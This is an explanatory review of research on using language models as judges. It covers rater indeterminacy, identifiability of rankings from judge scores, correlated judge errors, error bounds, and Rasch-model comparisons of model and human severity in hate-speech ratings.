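Losing this information matters mainly when people and judges break ties differently. Guerdan and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example that has one item and two judges. I have called the options Yes and No. The percentages for each judge describe repeated answers from the same model.

| | People | Judge Z | Judge W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 40% | 0% | 40% |
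| Accept only No | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Accept both | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Choice when both are acceptable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choose Yes when forced | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Accept Yes | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Accept No | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Judge W has exactly the same response sets as the people and differs only in how it breaks ties. Judge Z never finds Yes the only reasonable answer, yet its forced choices match the people's perfectly, because its tie-breaking happens to cancel out its different view of the item. An evaluator who compares forced choices will therefore prefer Z. If the rule is to block an item when at least half of raters accept Yes, W makes the same decision as the people and Z doesn't. (The paper gives 60% as the share of Z's answers that accept No, but the response sets add up to 100%. The corrected figure makes Z a worse match.)

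Guerdan and colleagues also prove a more general result, that two measures of agreement can rank some pair of judges in opposite orders unless one always improves when the other does. Measures based on forced choices and measures based on response sets generally don't have that relationship when the task is underspecified.

In their simulations, with 50 artificial judges and 100 items, choosing judges by ordinary agreement measures yielded good ones when the task was fully specified, and also when people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction. It yielded poor ones when the directions differed. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three per item on an underspecified one.

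### The experiment with real judges

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether real judges break ties differently, using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks. The tasks covered toxicity in online comments, four properties of SummEval summaries, factual consistency, two properties of chatbot replies, and three kinds of inference from short texts. Each model rated each item ten times, with both forced-choice and response-set prompts, so the researchers could measure its tie-breaking habits.

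The sensitivity parameter measures those habits. It is the *β* from the Cheesehead example, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. On SummEval fluency, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. If two judges each call a summary fluent 40% of the time, the one with a *β* of 0.10 accepts "fluent" 46% of the time and the one with a *β* of 0.53 accepts it 72% of the time, so only the second exceeds a 60% cut-off.

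The next step was to select a judge using each agreement measure and see how well it did on two practical jobs. One was content filtering, where the test is how often the judge and the people fall on the same side of a cut-off. The other was estimating prevalence, such as the share of a system's outputs that are toxic. (A judge can do well on prevalence while misclassifying many individual items, if its errors in the two directions cancel out.)

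On the toxicity task, the judge that did best in practice ranked seventh of eight by forced-choice agreement, and the judge that ranked first did 30% worse. For fluency, one of the measures based on soft aggregation ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a choice that added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. But on one of the inference tasks, forced-choice agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was highest for the judge that was also best at estimating prevalence.

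The worst loss has been fairly stable across versions of the work. It was 34% in an early analysis of toxicity with five models and up to 31% in the final paper by Guerdan and colleagues, which used nine. The best judge's position is less stable. In an example in the documentation for their code, the best judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, which ranks fourth under forced choice.

Multi-label agreement selected better judges than any forced-choice measure at every level of indeterminacy tested. It did nearly as well when most of the human data were forced choices and only 100 ratings (200 according to an appendix) were paired, meaning that the same person gave both a forced choice and a response set. The evaluator uses the pairs to estimate *β*, then applies that estimate to the rest of the data.

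### What evaluators can do

Guerdan and colleagues first recommend specifying the task fully where possible, by adding a Maybe or Tie option or a rule for resolving indeterminacy. Otherwise, they recommend collecting response sets and using multi-label agreement. An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can collect a small number of paired ratings.

If the evaluator can't collect new ratings, they can try a range of values for *β* and check whether the same judge keeps winning. Failing that, the advice is to compare the full distributions of forced choices instead of majority labels, but the recommended measure varies. The main text favours Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to judge, which heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people give. A caption in the appendix reports that the opposite direction works better, and the code documentation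 recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats people and judge symmetrically. The evaluator should probably try several measures and distrust a winner that depends on one of them.

Even with only gold labels, researchers can bound the error in the agreement figure. Guerdan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that any answer that is correct on at least one reasonable interpretation should count as correct. Suppose a judge matches the gold label on 70% of items, and researchers estimate from a random sample that 20% of items are indeterminate, meaning they have two reasonable answers. If the gold labels are reasonable, the judge's true score lies between 70% and 90%, because all the indeterminate items could be among its apparent mistakes. Knowing which items are indeterminate narrows the range. If the indeterminate items on which the judge missed the gold label make up 8% of all items, the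 upper limit falls to 78%.

Fully specifying the instruction has the same weakness as the five-fact rule for summaries. If raters were told to call a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list, the answer to the Cheesehead question would depend entirely on whether somebody had put "cheesehead" on the list.

A Maybe option at least keeps difficult cases visible. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how researchers who sort interview material into themes may put awkward passages in a temporary "miscellaneous" category, then use them to revise the themes. If a language model assigns every passage to a theme, the researchers have less reason to reconsider them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a similar point about content moderation and hiring, where a model's single reading of "hate speech" or "qualified" can replace a dispute people would otherwise have had. They accept that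 a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful, so their argument doesn't rule out forced choice, but it gives evaluators a reason to record which cases were close.

### Simulated response sets

The experiment's main weakness is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets by assuming a value of *β*, then repeated the analysis for values across the range they had measured in the judges. The experiment therefore shows what happens if people have hidden second ratings to that degree, but not whether they do.

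The best measure based on the full distribution of forced choices did almost as well as multi-label agreement until the human *β* reached about 0.2 to 0.3. If *β* is lower than that among real raters, collecting response sets may not be worth much extra effort. Majority labels, however, performed poorly even at low values of *β*.

The experiment also assumes that *β* is the same for every item in a task, which is unlikely. People who reject "derogatory" for the Cheesehead sentence may well accept Yes too, while people who reject it for "William is a good cook" probably won't. The assumption makes the repair with 100 paired ratings look easier than it would be, because the evaluator has to estimate only one number. If half of the 100 raters choose No and *β* is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.065, so the estimate of how many people accept Yes would be off by only about three percentage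 points.

Now suppose half the items are ambiguous, with a *β* of 0.6, and half are clear, with a *β* of 0, and that 40% of people choose Yes on each item. The true share who accept Yes is 76% for the ambiguous items and 40% for the clear ones. An evaluator who uses the average *β* of 0.3 would estimate 58% for all of them and, with a 60% cut-off, wouldn't block any. Paired ratings could still help if the evaluator had enough of them to estimate *β* separately for different kinds of item.

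Some failures of forced choice also depend on how the experiment uses the judges. In the fluency example, the assumed human *β* was 0, so people had no hidden second ratings. The error arose because the analysis selected the judge by its forced choices but took its final decisions from its response sets. An evaluator who used the same forced-choice prompt for both validation and the real work would avoid that mismatch.

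The choice of data probably affected the results too. The toxicity sample consisted of comments on which people had disagreed, so the 30% loss may be larger than it would be on ordinary comments. SummEval has eight ratings per summary, which matches its number of experts and crowdworkers combined, and those two groups barely agreed with each other. Three of the other tasks had only three ratings per item, so the share of people choosing Yes could only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1.

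The test provides little evidence about scales with more than two or three options. The analysis counted SummEval's 4s and 5s as positive and all lower scores as negative, because eight ratings are too few to estimate the shares of 31 response sets. A rater who finds both a 2 and a 3 reasonable for the Patoulidis summary would therefore no longer show indeterminacy, while one who finds both a 3 and a 4 reasonable still would. The framework doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a factuality rating from 1 to 100.

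GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also generations behind the judges available at the end of 2026, so the range from 0.10 to 0.53 doesn't show how current models break ties. The identifiability theorem holds for any model, so a better judge still can't recover information that the human raters never gave.

### What counts as reasonable?

Raters may also interpret "reasonable" differently when they choose their response sets. One may select every option that somebody could defend, while another selects only those they would defend themselves. This resembles a difference in severity, but it concerns how strong the case for a rating must be before the rater accepts it. If the flexible group in the Cheesehead example is only more generous with the word "reasonable", its 65% and the divided group's 50% aren't comparable, and the platform's cut-off treats two similar groups differently.

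The 2024 definition is especially sensitive to this, because one reasonable interpretation is enough to make an answer correct. On items where both answers qualify, a judge that always answers Yes gets a perfect score. The later framework is stricter because it counts how many raters accept each option and lets the evaluator set the cut-off. But somebody still has to choose the raters, and Guerdan and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as a matter of policy.

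Response sets leave out some information that forced choice can capture. A person who strongly prefers No but concedes that Yes is defensible gives the same response set as a person who is torn between them. If most of the people who accept both answers lean towards No, a platform might reasonably want to know that before it blocks the comment. Collecting both a forced choice and a response set from the same raters would show which way they lean and how many would accept the other answer, but each person would have to answer two questions.

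## Can judges' scores alone reveal the true ranking?

Suppose the earlier problems do not arise, so every answer has one correct score, everyone agrees what that score means, and the only problem is that LLM judges sometimes give the wrong one. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator can work out which AI systems are better from the judges' scores alone, with no correct scores to check them against. They call these systems candidates and define the true ranking by the average correct score of each candidate's answers.

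The answer depends mainly on how many levels the scale has and on whether each judge makes the same kinds of mistake with every candidate.

### How a judge's errors change the scores

A confusion matrix shows, for each correct score, how often a judge gives each possible score. This is the matrix for a judge that mistakenly gives a score of 1 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 2, and is otherwise always right.

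| Correct score | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose 20% of a candidate's answers deserve a 1, 40% deserve a 2 and 40% deserve a 3. The judge scores them correctly, except that it gives a 1 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 2. As a result, 36% of the answers get a 1, 24% get a 2 and 40% get a 3. An evaluator who knew the judge's error rates could work backwards from these shares to the correct ones, but an evaluator without correct scores doesn't know those rates.

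If a judge could have a completely different matrix for each candidate, its scores would generally not be enough to determine the ranking. Vossler and colleagues consider judges with one matrix for all candidates, a condition they call strong constancy. Under this condition, answers with the same correct score have the same chance of each rating, whichever candidate wrote them. The judge can still make more mistakes with one candidate than another if more of its answers have correct scores that the judge tends to get wrong. The judge above, for example, would do most harm to a candidate with many 2s.

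A weaker condition, moderate constancy, makes an exception for the judge's own answers, since models often favour their own work. Under either condition, the judge must also become less likely to give the lowest score as the correct score rises. This rules out a judge that uses the scale in reverse.

### Why two levels can be enough

On a pass/fail scale, one judge that meets the strong condition is enough to recover the ranking, given enough questions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A candidate that is right 20% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The weak candidate's score is 22 points too high and the strong one's is 6 points too low, so the gap shrinks from 70 points to 42, but the order is still correct.

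Ranking candidates by pass rate works for any judge that passes good answers more often than bad ones. If the judge passes a share *s* of good answers and a share *f* of bad ones, a candidate that gives a good answer with probability *p* has a pass rate of *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. Because *s* is greater than *f*, this rate rises with *p*, so the evaluator can rank the candidates without knowing *s* or *f*.

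Vossler and colleagues prove that two judges and four candidates are sufficient when the judges are also candidates and may favour themselves. If the judges are X and Y and the other candidates are C and D, the evaluator discards X's rating of X and Y's rating of Y, then uses C and D as fixed points to connect the judges' scales, much as the freezing and boiling points of water connect Celsius to Fahrenheit.

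| | Pass rate for C | Pass rate for D | Pass rate for the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 40% | 60% | 70% (for Y) |
| Judge Y | 30% | 40% | 50% (for X) |

Y has a higher pass rate than X, 70% against 50%, but Y's rate comes from X, the more generous judge. On X's scores, Y is 1.5 times as far above C as D is, and on Y's scores, X is twice as far above C as D is. X is therefore better than Y, although neither judge gave a usable rating of both.

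### How three levels can reverse the ranking

With three levels, the evaluator can meet all the same conditions and still not know which candidate is ahead. Suppose a judge gives candidates A and B these scores over a very large number of questions.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed shares of 1, 2 and 3 | 30%, 42%, 28% | 36%, 24%, 40% |
| Correct shares if the judge is perfect | 30%, 42%, 28% | 36%, 24%, 40% |
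| Average correct score | 1.98 | 2.04 |
| Correct shares if the judge gives a 1 to 40% of 2s | 2%, 70%, 28% | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| Average correct score | 2.26 | 2.20 |

B wins if the judge is perfect, but A wins if the judge has the confusion matrix shown earlier. That judge gives only 60% of true 2s a score of 2, so A's observed 42% implies a true share of 0.42/0.6 = 70%, and most of A's 1s were really 2s. B gains less from the correction because it has fewer 2s.

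The judge treats both candidates alike in both cases, and a better answer never has a worse chance of a good score. The two candidates tie at 2.12 if the judge scores 25% of the answers that deserve a 2 as 1s. The scores rule out a few possibilities but leave both rankings open. For example, the error rate can't exceed about 42%, because A would then need a negative number of answers that deserve a 1.

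Vossler and colleagues explain this with a triangle. Its corners stand for candidates that get all 1s, all 2s or all 3s, and every other mixture of scores is a point inside it or on an edge. (The general name is a simplex, which on a two-level scale is a line.) Each row of the confusion matrix is also a mixture of scores, so the three rows mark the corners of a smaller triangle that represents the judge. A candidate's observed scores always lie within the judge's triangle, and the closer they are to the judge's corner for 2, the more of the candidate's answers deserve a 2.

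A perfect judge's triangle fills the whole space, but the evaluator can see only the candidates' points, and many different triangles could enclose them. If the corners of the judge's triangle are raised to heights of 1, 2 and 3 and a flat sheet is stretched across them, the sheet's height at a candidate's point is that candidate's average correct score. Moving the corner for 2 tilts the sheet in another direction, which can lift A above B. On a two-level scale, the sheet is only a line from fail to pass. It can become steeper or flatter, but the same end stays higher, so the candidates' order doesn't change.

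The second theorem shows more generally that, on any scale with three or more levels, some candidates can't be ranked from the distribution of each judge's scores, however many judges there are. The proof starts with a judge under which two candidates tie, then shows that small changes to that judge's matrix in opposite directions give opposite winners. Not every ranking is uncertain, though. If one candidate gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, their order may be clear under any plausible judge.

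### Could a panel catch its own mistakes?

More judges don't help in the example if they all report the same shares, because they could all be perfect or all be scoring 40% of the 2s as 1s. But the theorem uses only each judge's totals, and an evaluator would normally also know which judges agreed on which answers, which can help. Perfect judges would agree on every answer, while two judges who each scored a random 40% of the 2s as 1s would disagree on 48% of the 2s, which is about a third of A's answers.

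*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that, for pass/fail ratings, patterns of agreement among three judges can reveal the judges' error rates and the true pass rate without any human labels. All three judges must be better than chance, and their errors must be independent once the correct answer and the relevant features of the item are fixed. If the judges all give a 1 to the same items that deserve a 2, they agree as often as perfect judges would, so their scores alone don't reveal the error.

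Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the judges' errors can depend on one another in any way, the panel's verdicts are consistent with any true pass rate from 0% to 100%. The evaluator can't rule out that good and bad answers produce the same pattern of verdicts. This doesn't contradict the pass/fail theorem, which assumes that the judge can tell good from bad and recovers the order of the candidates, not how good each one is.

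Independent error looks like a poor assumption for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. With *k* judges and an average correlation *φ*, the equivalent number of independent votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), which is 2.18 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth about 2.6 independent votes.

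Some of those shared errors may have been reasonable answers, because Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But models also share errors on questions with definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions of this kind. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing a panel's models with better ones may not make their errors more independent.

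### Do judges err alike on every candidate?

The pass/fail theorem is only useful if judges come close to constancy, and there is good evidence that some don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues used models as judges, and each judge marked an answer correct if it matched its own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it shared some of their mistakes. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Judges that assess reasoning rather than compare answers may behave differently, but they could have the same blind spots.

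Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal with right/wrong ratings. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its Youden index, which is the share of right answers passed plus the share of wrong answers failed, minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. (Zero means no better than chance.)

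Fiedler then tried to correct the scores with one pair of error rates for both models. This made the mistake worse, with an estimated gap of −33 points and a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Correcting each model's scores with human-labelled answers from that model gave the right winner but overstated its lead, with an estimate of about 15 points.

A judge can violate constancy without knowing which system it is rating. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that read transcripts of AI agents using websites. One judge recognised 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts but only 36% in the longest third. Suppose one agent produces long transcripts and succeeds 60% of the time, while another produces short ones and succeeds 50% of the time. At these recognition rates, even a judge that never passes a failure would pass the first agent 22% of the time and the second 44%. The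 analysis doesn't show that length itself causes the errors, but the ranking would be wrong whether or not it does.

### Uncertainty about the judge

A normal confidence interval doesn't account for any of this, because it measures only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from having asked only some of the possible questions. If the judge in the reversal example scored 10,000 answers from each candidate, a standard 95% interval for B's lead would run from about 0.04 to 0.08. The evaluator would be very confident that B was ahead, even if the judge was turning 2s into 1s and A was really better. Asking more questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct for how the judge uses the scale.

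Vossler and colleagues include both kinds of uncertainty in a Bayesian model. Its prior assigns a plausibility to each possible confusion matrix before the evaluator looks at any scores, with higher plausibility for matrices in which a judge's ratings rise with the correct score. The model then updates the prior using the scores and produces a range of plausible ranks for each candidate.

They tested how much the rankings depended on two settings. The first controls how good the judges are likely to be, and changing it barely affected the rankings on any of five benchmarks. The second controls how much a judge's behaviour can vary between candidates. They raised it from zero to a level where the variable part was expected to make up about 90% of the effect, and measured how well the new ranking correlated with the original.

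| Benchmark | Levels | Ranking as constancy was relaxed | Bayesian coverage | Bootstrap coverage | Averaging coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 2 | Held, above 0.95 | 89% | 56% | 13% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 | Moved, 0.77 | 100% | 47% | 21% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 3 | Moved, 0.86 | 74% | 37% | 23% |
| SummEval | 5 | Held, above 0.95 | 92% | 73% | 27% |
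| MT-Bench | 5 | Held, above 0.95 | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Coverage is the share of candidates whose true rank fell within the method's 95% interval, so it should be about 95%. The bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeatedly redrawing the questions from the data. Simple averaging gives each candidate a single rank with no interval, so its coverage is presumably the share of candidates it ranked exactly right.

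The number of levels doesn't predict which rankings were stable. MMLU-Pro has two levels, but its ranking moved the most, while the rankings on both five-level benchmarks were stable. Separation between candidates seems to have mattered more. On MT-Bench the candidates were far apart in the triangle, but on Omni-MATH they clustered near the middle, where small changes to the judge can reorder them.

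The Bayesian intervals reflected the uncertainty better, mainly because they were wider. But the Bayesian rankings were not always more accurate. On GPQA, simple averaging had a slightly higher correlation with the true ranking (0.922 against 0.916). The sensitivity test compares the model's rankings only with one another, so a stable ranking can still be wrong. On Omni-MATH, the "true" scores came from the same LLM judges, this time given a reference solution.

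The results also depended on the prior more than the stability test suggests. When Vossler and colleagues tried two other priors instead, the correlation with the true ranking fell to −0.56 on GPQA with one and to −0.89 on MMLU-Pro with the other. The second prior put the candidates almost in reverse order because it allowed for a judge that gives worse candidates higher scores, and such a judge fitted the scores just as well.

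Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, found the same dependence on priors in pairwise comparisons. If a judge keeps preferring a long answer, the answer may be better or the judge may favor length. When each answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, both explanations predict the same verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which was right. Any claim to have removed the bias from such data therefore rests on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. Showing the judge the same content at two lengths would provide the missing evidence. Models that weight judges have a similar problem. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), a judge's weight reflects how well it fits the ranking the model has learned, which may be wrong.

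### Putting limits on the judge's errors

A more direct approach is to find an upper limit on the judge's errors. In the reversal example, the evaluator could trust B's lead if they could show that the judge scores fewer than 25% of true 2s as 1s and makes no other errors. The evaluator doesn't need the exact error rate, but does need some correct scores to establish the limit.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses pass/fail ratings to estimate how often a system fails, combining a small set of answers with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's labels. Suppose people find 20 failures among 100 answers, and the judge flags 16 of those failures and 8 of the 80 good answers. The method turns these counts into plausible ranges, by default 75% credible intervals, for the share of failures and the share of good answers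 that the judge flags. Here the judge probably flags between 67% and 87% of failures and between 7% and 15% of good answers.

If the judge then flags 26% of a very large unlabelled set, the ranges allow a failure rate between about 15% and 32%. The method selects the rate that best fits both sets of data while keeping the judge's error rates within their ranges. More human labels narrow the ranges.

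The limits keep a small, unlucky sample from producing an absurd estimate of the judge, but they introduce bias if they are wrong. Shen and colleagues show, for the simpler case of fixed error rates, that this bias remains however much data the evaluator collects, so an unconstrained estimate is more accurate with enough data. When only 5% of answers are failures, a mistake about how often the judge flags good answers causes 19 times as much error as an equal mistake about how often it catches failures.

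In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that set separate limits according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions are useful when human labels are expensive, but the method estimates one system's failure rate at a time and doesn't yet handle scales with three or more levels.

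Chen and colleagues show that limits on a panel's error rates can narrow the range of possible failure rates, even when the panel's mistakes are correlated. If a panel flags half the answers, and the evaluator knows that it catches at least 80% of failures and clears at least 80% of good answers, the failure rate must be between 37.5% and 62.5%. When two systems' ranges overlap, either system could be better, so Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a set of possible ranks.

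Having people check a random sample of each system's answers requires fewer assumptions about the judge. In a partly simulated test with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting every agent's scores with the same error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts. Estimates based on random human checks had a bias below 0.003.

### When there is no true score

All these results assume that each answer has a correct score. If raters don't share a scale, the evaluator has to decide what counts as an error as well as deal with the judges' errors. The problem is therefore at least as hard as the one in the three-level theorem, where scores can't settle the ranking even though a correct one exists.

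Comparing averages also still depends on treating the steps between ratings as equal. In the reversal example, if users think a 2 should count as 2.5, A leads by 2.19 to 2.16 even with a perfect judge. A pass/fail scale avoids this problem because the order is the same whatever values are used, as long as a pass is worth more than a fail.

The theory's reassuring result, the pass/fail theorem, is harder to apply when raters don't share a scale. Suppose relevance is pass/fail, and one evaluator takes it to mean coverage of the key points. A judge that penalizes padding will fail many summaries that this evaluator considers good, especially from a system that writes at length. By this evaluator's standard, the judge doesn't err alike on every candidate, so the theorem no longer applies. The same judge might meet the condition for an evaluator who also penalizes padding.

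Human labels don't settle which evaluator is right. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers gave almost unrelated ratings to the same summaries, so a judge would have different error rates against the two groups. An evaluator could use those rates to calculate two narrow, non-overlapping intervals for the same system. More labels from either group would only narrow that group's interval.

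## Do LLM judges share a scale with people, or with one another?

Evaluators who use a language model to rate toxicity or essay quality usually assume that its scores mean the same thing as a person's. Comparing average scores is a poor check, because a judge that rates comments as more hateful than people do may have a lower threshold for high ratings, or it may count different things as hateful. Subtracting a constant from its scores corrects only for the first. Sachdeva and Boudol tried to distinguish these possibilities with a statistical model that researchers have long used to study human examiners.

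### The many-facet Rasch model

The human ratings came from an earlier project by Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), described in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They paid 11,143 crowdworkers in the United States to rate 50,070 social media comments. The researchers placed hate speech on a spectrum that runs from support for a group, through neutral remarks, bias, hostility and dehumanization, to calls for genocide. The workers answered ten questions about each comment. The mildest were about its sentiment and whether it was respectful, and the most serious were about whether it dehumanized a group, called for violence against it, or called for killing many of its members. Nine questions had five possible responses, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The other was whether the comment was hate speech, with the options Yes, No and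 Unclear.

For two neighbouring responses, say "agree" and "strongly agree", the model predicts the odds that a rater picks the more hateful one:

log(odds) = *h* − *d* − *s* − *t*

The researchers want to measure the hatefulness of the comment, *h*. The difficulty of the question, *d*, is high for questions like the one about mass killing, because raters say yes only if a comment is extreme. The rater's severity is *s*. The threshold, *t*, belongs to the step between the two responses, since moving someone from "agree" to "strongly agree" may take more than moving them from "disagree" to "neither".

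Suppose *h* is 2, *d* is 0.5, *s* is 0.5 and *t* is 1. The log-odds are 0, so the rater is equally likely to choose either response. For a rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "strongly agree". All four terms are on one scale, so a one-point difference between raters has the same effect as a one-point difference between comments.

A high severity here means that the rater is slow to call a comment hateful, so a moderator who deletes everything might seem severe but would have a low *s*. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same model to ratings of summaries, where "severe" has the more natural meaning of a hard marker. It replaces *h* with the quality of the summary and *d* with the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion.

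The model can distinguish a severe rater from one who happened to see mild comments only if raters score some of the same comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each worker 20 ordinary comments, which other workers also rated, and 6 from a shared reference set. If two workers rate the same comments differently, the model attributes the difference to severity and adjusts for it in their other ratings.

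This would help with the judge who never scores above 3, but only if raters differ by a constant. Kennedy and colleagues allow two raters to respond differently to the same comment, but they need each rater to interpret the questions consistently, so that one number can sum up that rater's style. A single value of *s* can't describe someone who is strict about insults and lenient about threats. The model also doesn't guarantee that the scale is good because, as they point out, raters can agree on a biased assessment.

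### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol put the ten questions to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the older Llama 3.3 70B. In one analysis, they built a new scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. In another, they fixed the hatefulness of 70 comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from human ratings, then located each model among the human raters. Each of the 70 comments had more than 200 human ratings.

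The comments fell in nearly the same order on the models' own scale as on the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. Models and people therefore seem to be rating broadly the same thing, although the choice of comments probably raised the correlation. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately collected many supportive and many very hateful comments but relatively few neutral ones, and it is easier to agree on an order when the differences are large.

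On the human scale, all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. The odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses were 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4, and 3.6 times as high for Llama, as for a rater with a severity of zero. The median person is an American crowdworker from 2019, so some of the gap could reflect who the workers were or how norms have changed since then.

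Sachdeva and Boudol estimated severities for 33 models and compared them with a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.52, so more capable models tended to flag less readily, which generally brought them closer to the median person. But capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company could differ widely. Changes in training, the spread of reasoning models and better judgement could all produce the trend.

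Severity also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, so that the one about genocide came first and the one about sentiment last, most models became less likely to flag content as hateful. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful response fell by nearly half.

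### Where one number for severity fails

A language model's overall severity doesn't show how its severity varies between questions. To measure this variation, Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the statistical model for each pairing of a language model and a question. If the language models differed from people only in overall severity, all 90 terms would be close to zero, but 30 were significantly different from zero.

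All nine models were more likely to call a comment "hate speech" than their overall severity would predict, and generally less likely to call it dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. When a comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language, about 65% of people said it was dehumanizing, compared with 22% of the models. When another comment described violence against disabled people, roughly 88% of each group called it violent, but 75% of people also said it called for mass killing, compared with 11% of the models.

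Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally than people do, but apply the general label to almost any negative language near the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes the second tendency. The models' answer about the immigrant comment is reasonable on a literal reading, since being rude to someone about their English doesn't compare them to an animal. But the crowdworkers' answers define the scale, and many crowdworkers evidently had a broader idea of dehumanization.

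The target of a comment also mattered. All nine models were more likely to flag comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. These figures don't show whether the models or the crowdworkers were unfair, because the analysis uses the crowdworkers' ratings as the baseline.

### Responses out of order

A question with five responses has four thresholds. If the thresholds rise in order, each response is the most likely choice for comments in some part of the scale. Otherwise, at least one of the middle responses is never the most likely choice, at any level of hatefulness.

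The models' thresholds rose in order for the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation, and whether a comment attacks or defends a group. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, they followed no overall order. Yet the models agreed well with one another on violence, with an alpha of 0.758. (On genocide, alpha was only 0.547.)

Judges can agree perfectly while using only part of a scale. Suppose nine judges all choose "strongly disagree" for the same 90 comments and "strongly agree" for the other 10. Alpha is a perfect 1, but the judges never use three of the five responses, so they are in effect answering a yes-or-no question.

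Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, describe a long dispute over whether disordered thresholds show that the responses themselves are in the wrong order. An example in the Winsteps software manual, on the page *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, suggests that they don't necessarily. In the example, 500 people fall in category 0, 10 in category 1 and 490 in category 2, so the thresholds are roughly ln(500/10) = 3.9 and ln(10/490) = −3.9. These are badly out of order because the middle category is very narrow, even though the data fit the model perfectly.

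Categories can also be out of order when the thresholds are not. *Category Disordering (disordered categories) vs. Threshold Disordering (disordered thresholds)* describes patient records in which someone has swapped levels 1 and 2. The patients recorded at level 1 then have a higher average score than those at level 2, but the thresholds still rise in order.

The result for violence therefore probably means that the models seldom used the middle responses. It doesn't show that they gave "agree" to less violent comments than "disagree". Crowdworkers had similar trouble, and the analysis of their ratings merged the five responses on dehumanization, violence and genocide into two. Averaging five-point ratings on these questions relies on distinctions that neither the models nor the crowdworkers drew reliably.

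### Six judges and the word "safe"

Judges can also differ sharply from one another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found this when they compared verdicts on safety in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They used 356 queries, mostly taken or adapted from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench 2024. 300 of the queries asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields, such as assessing someone's credit from their financial details. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

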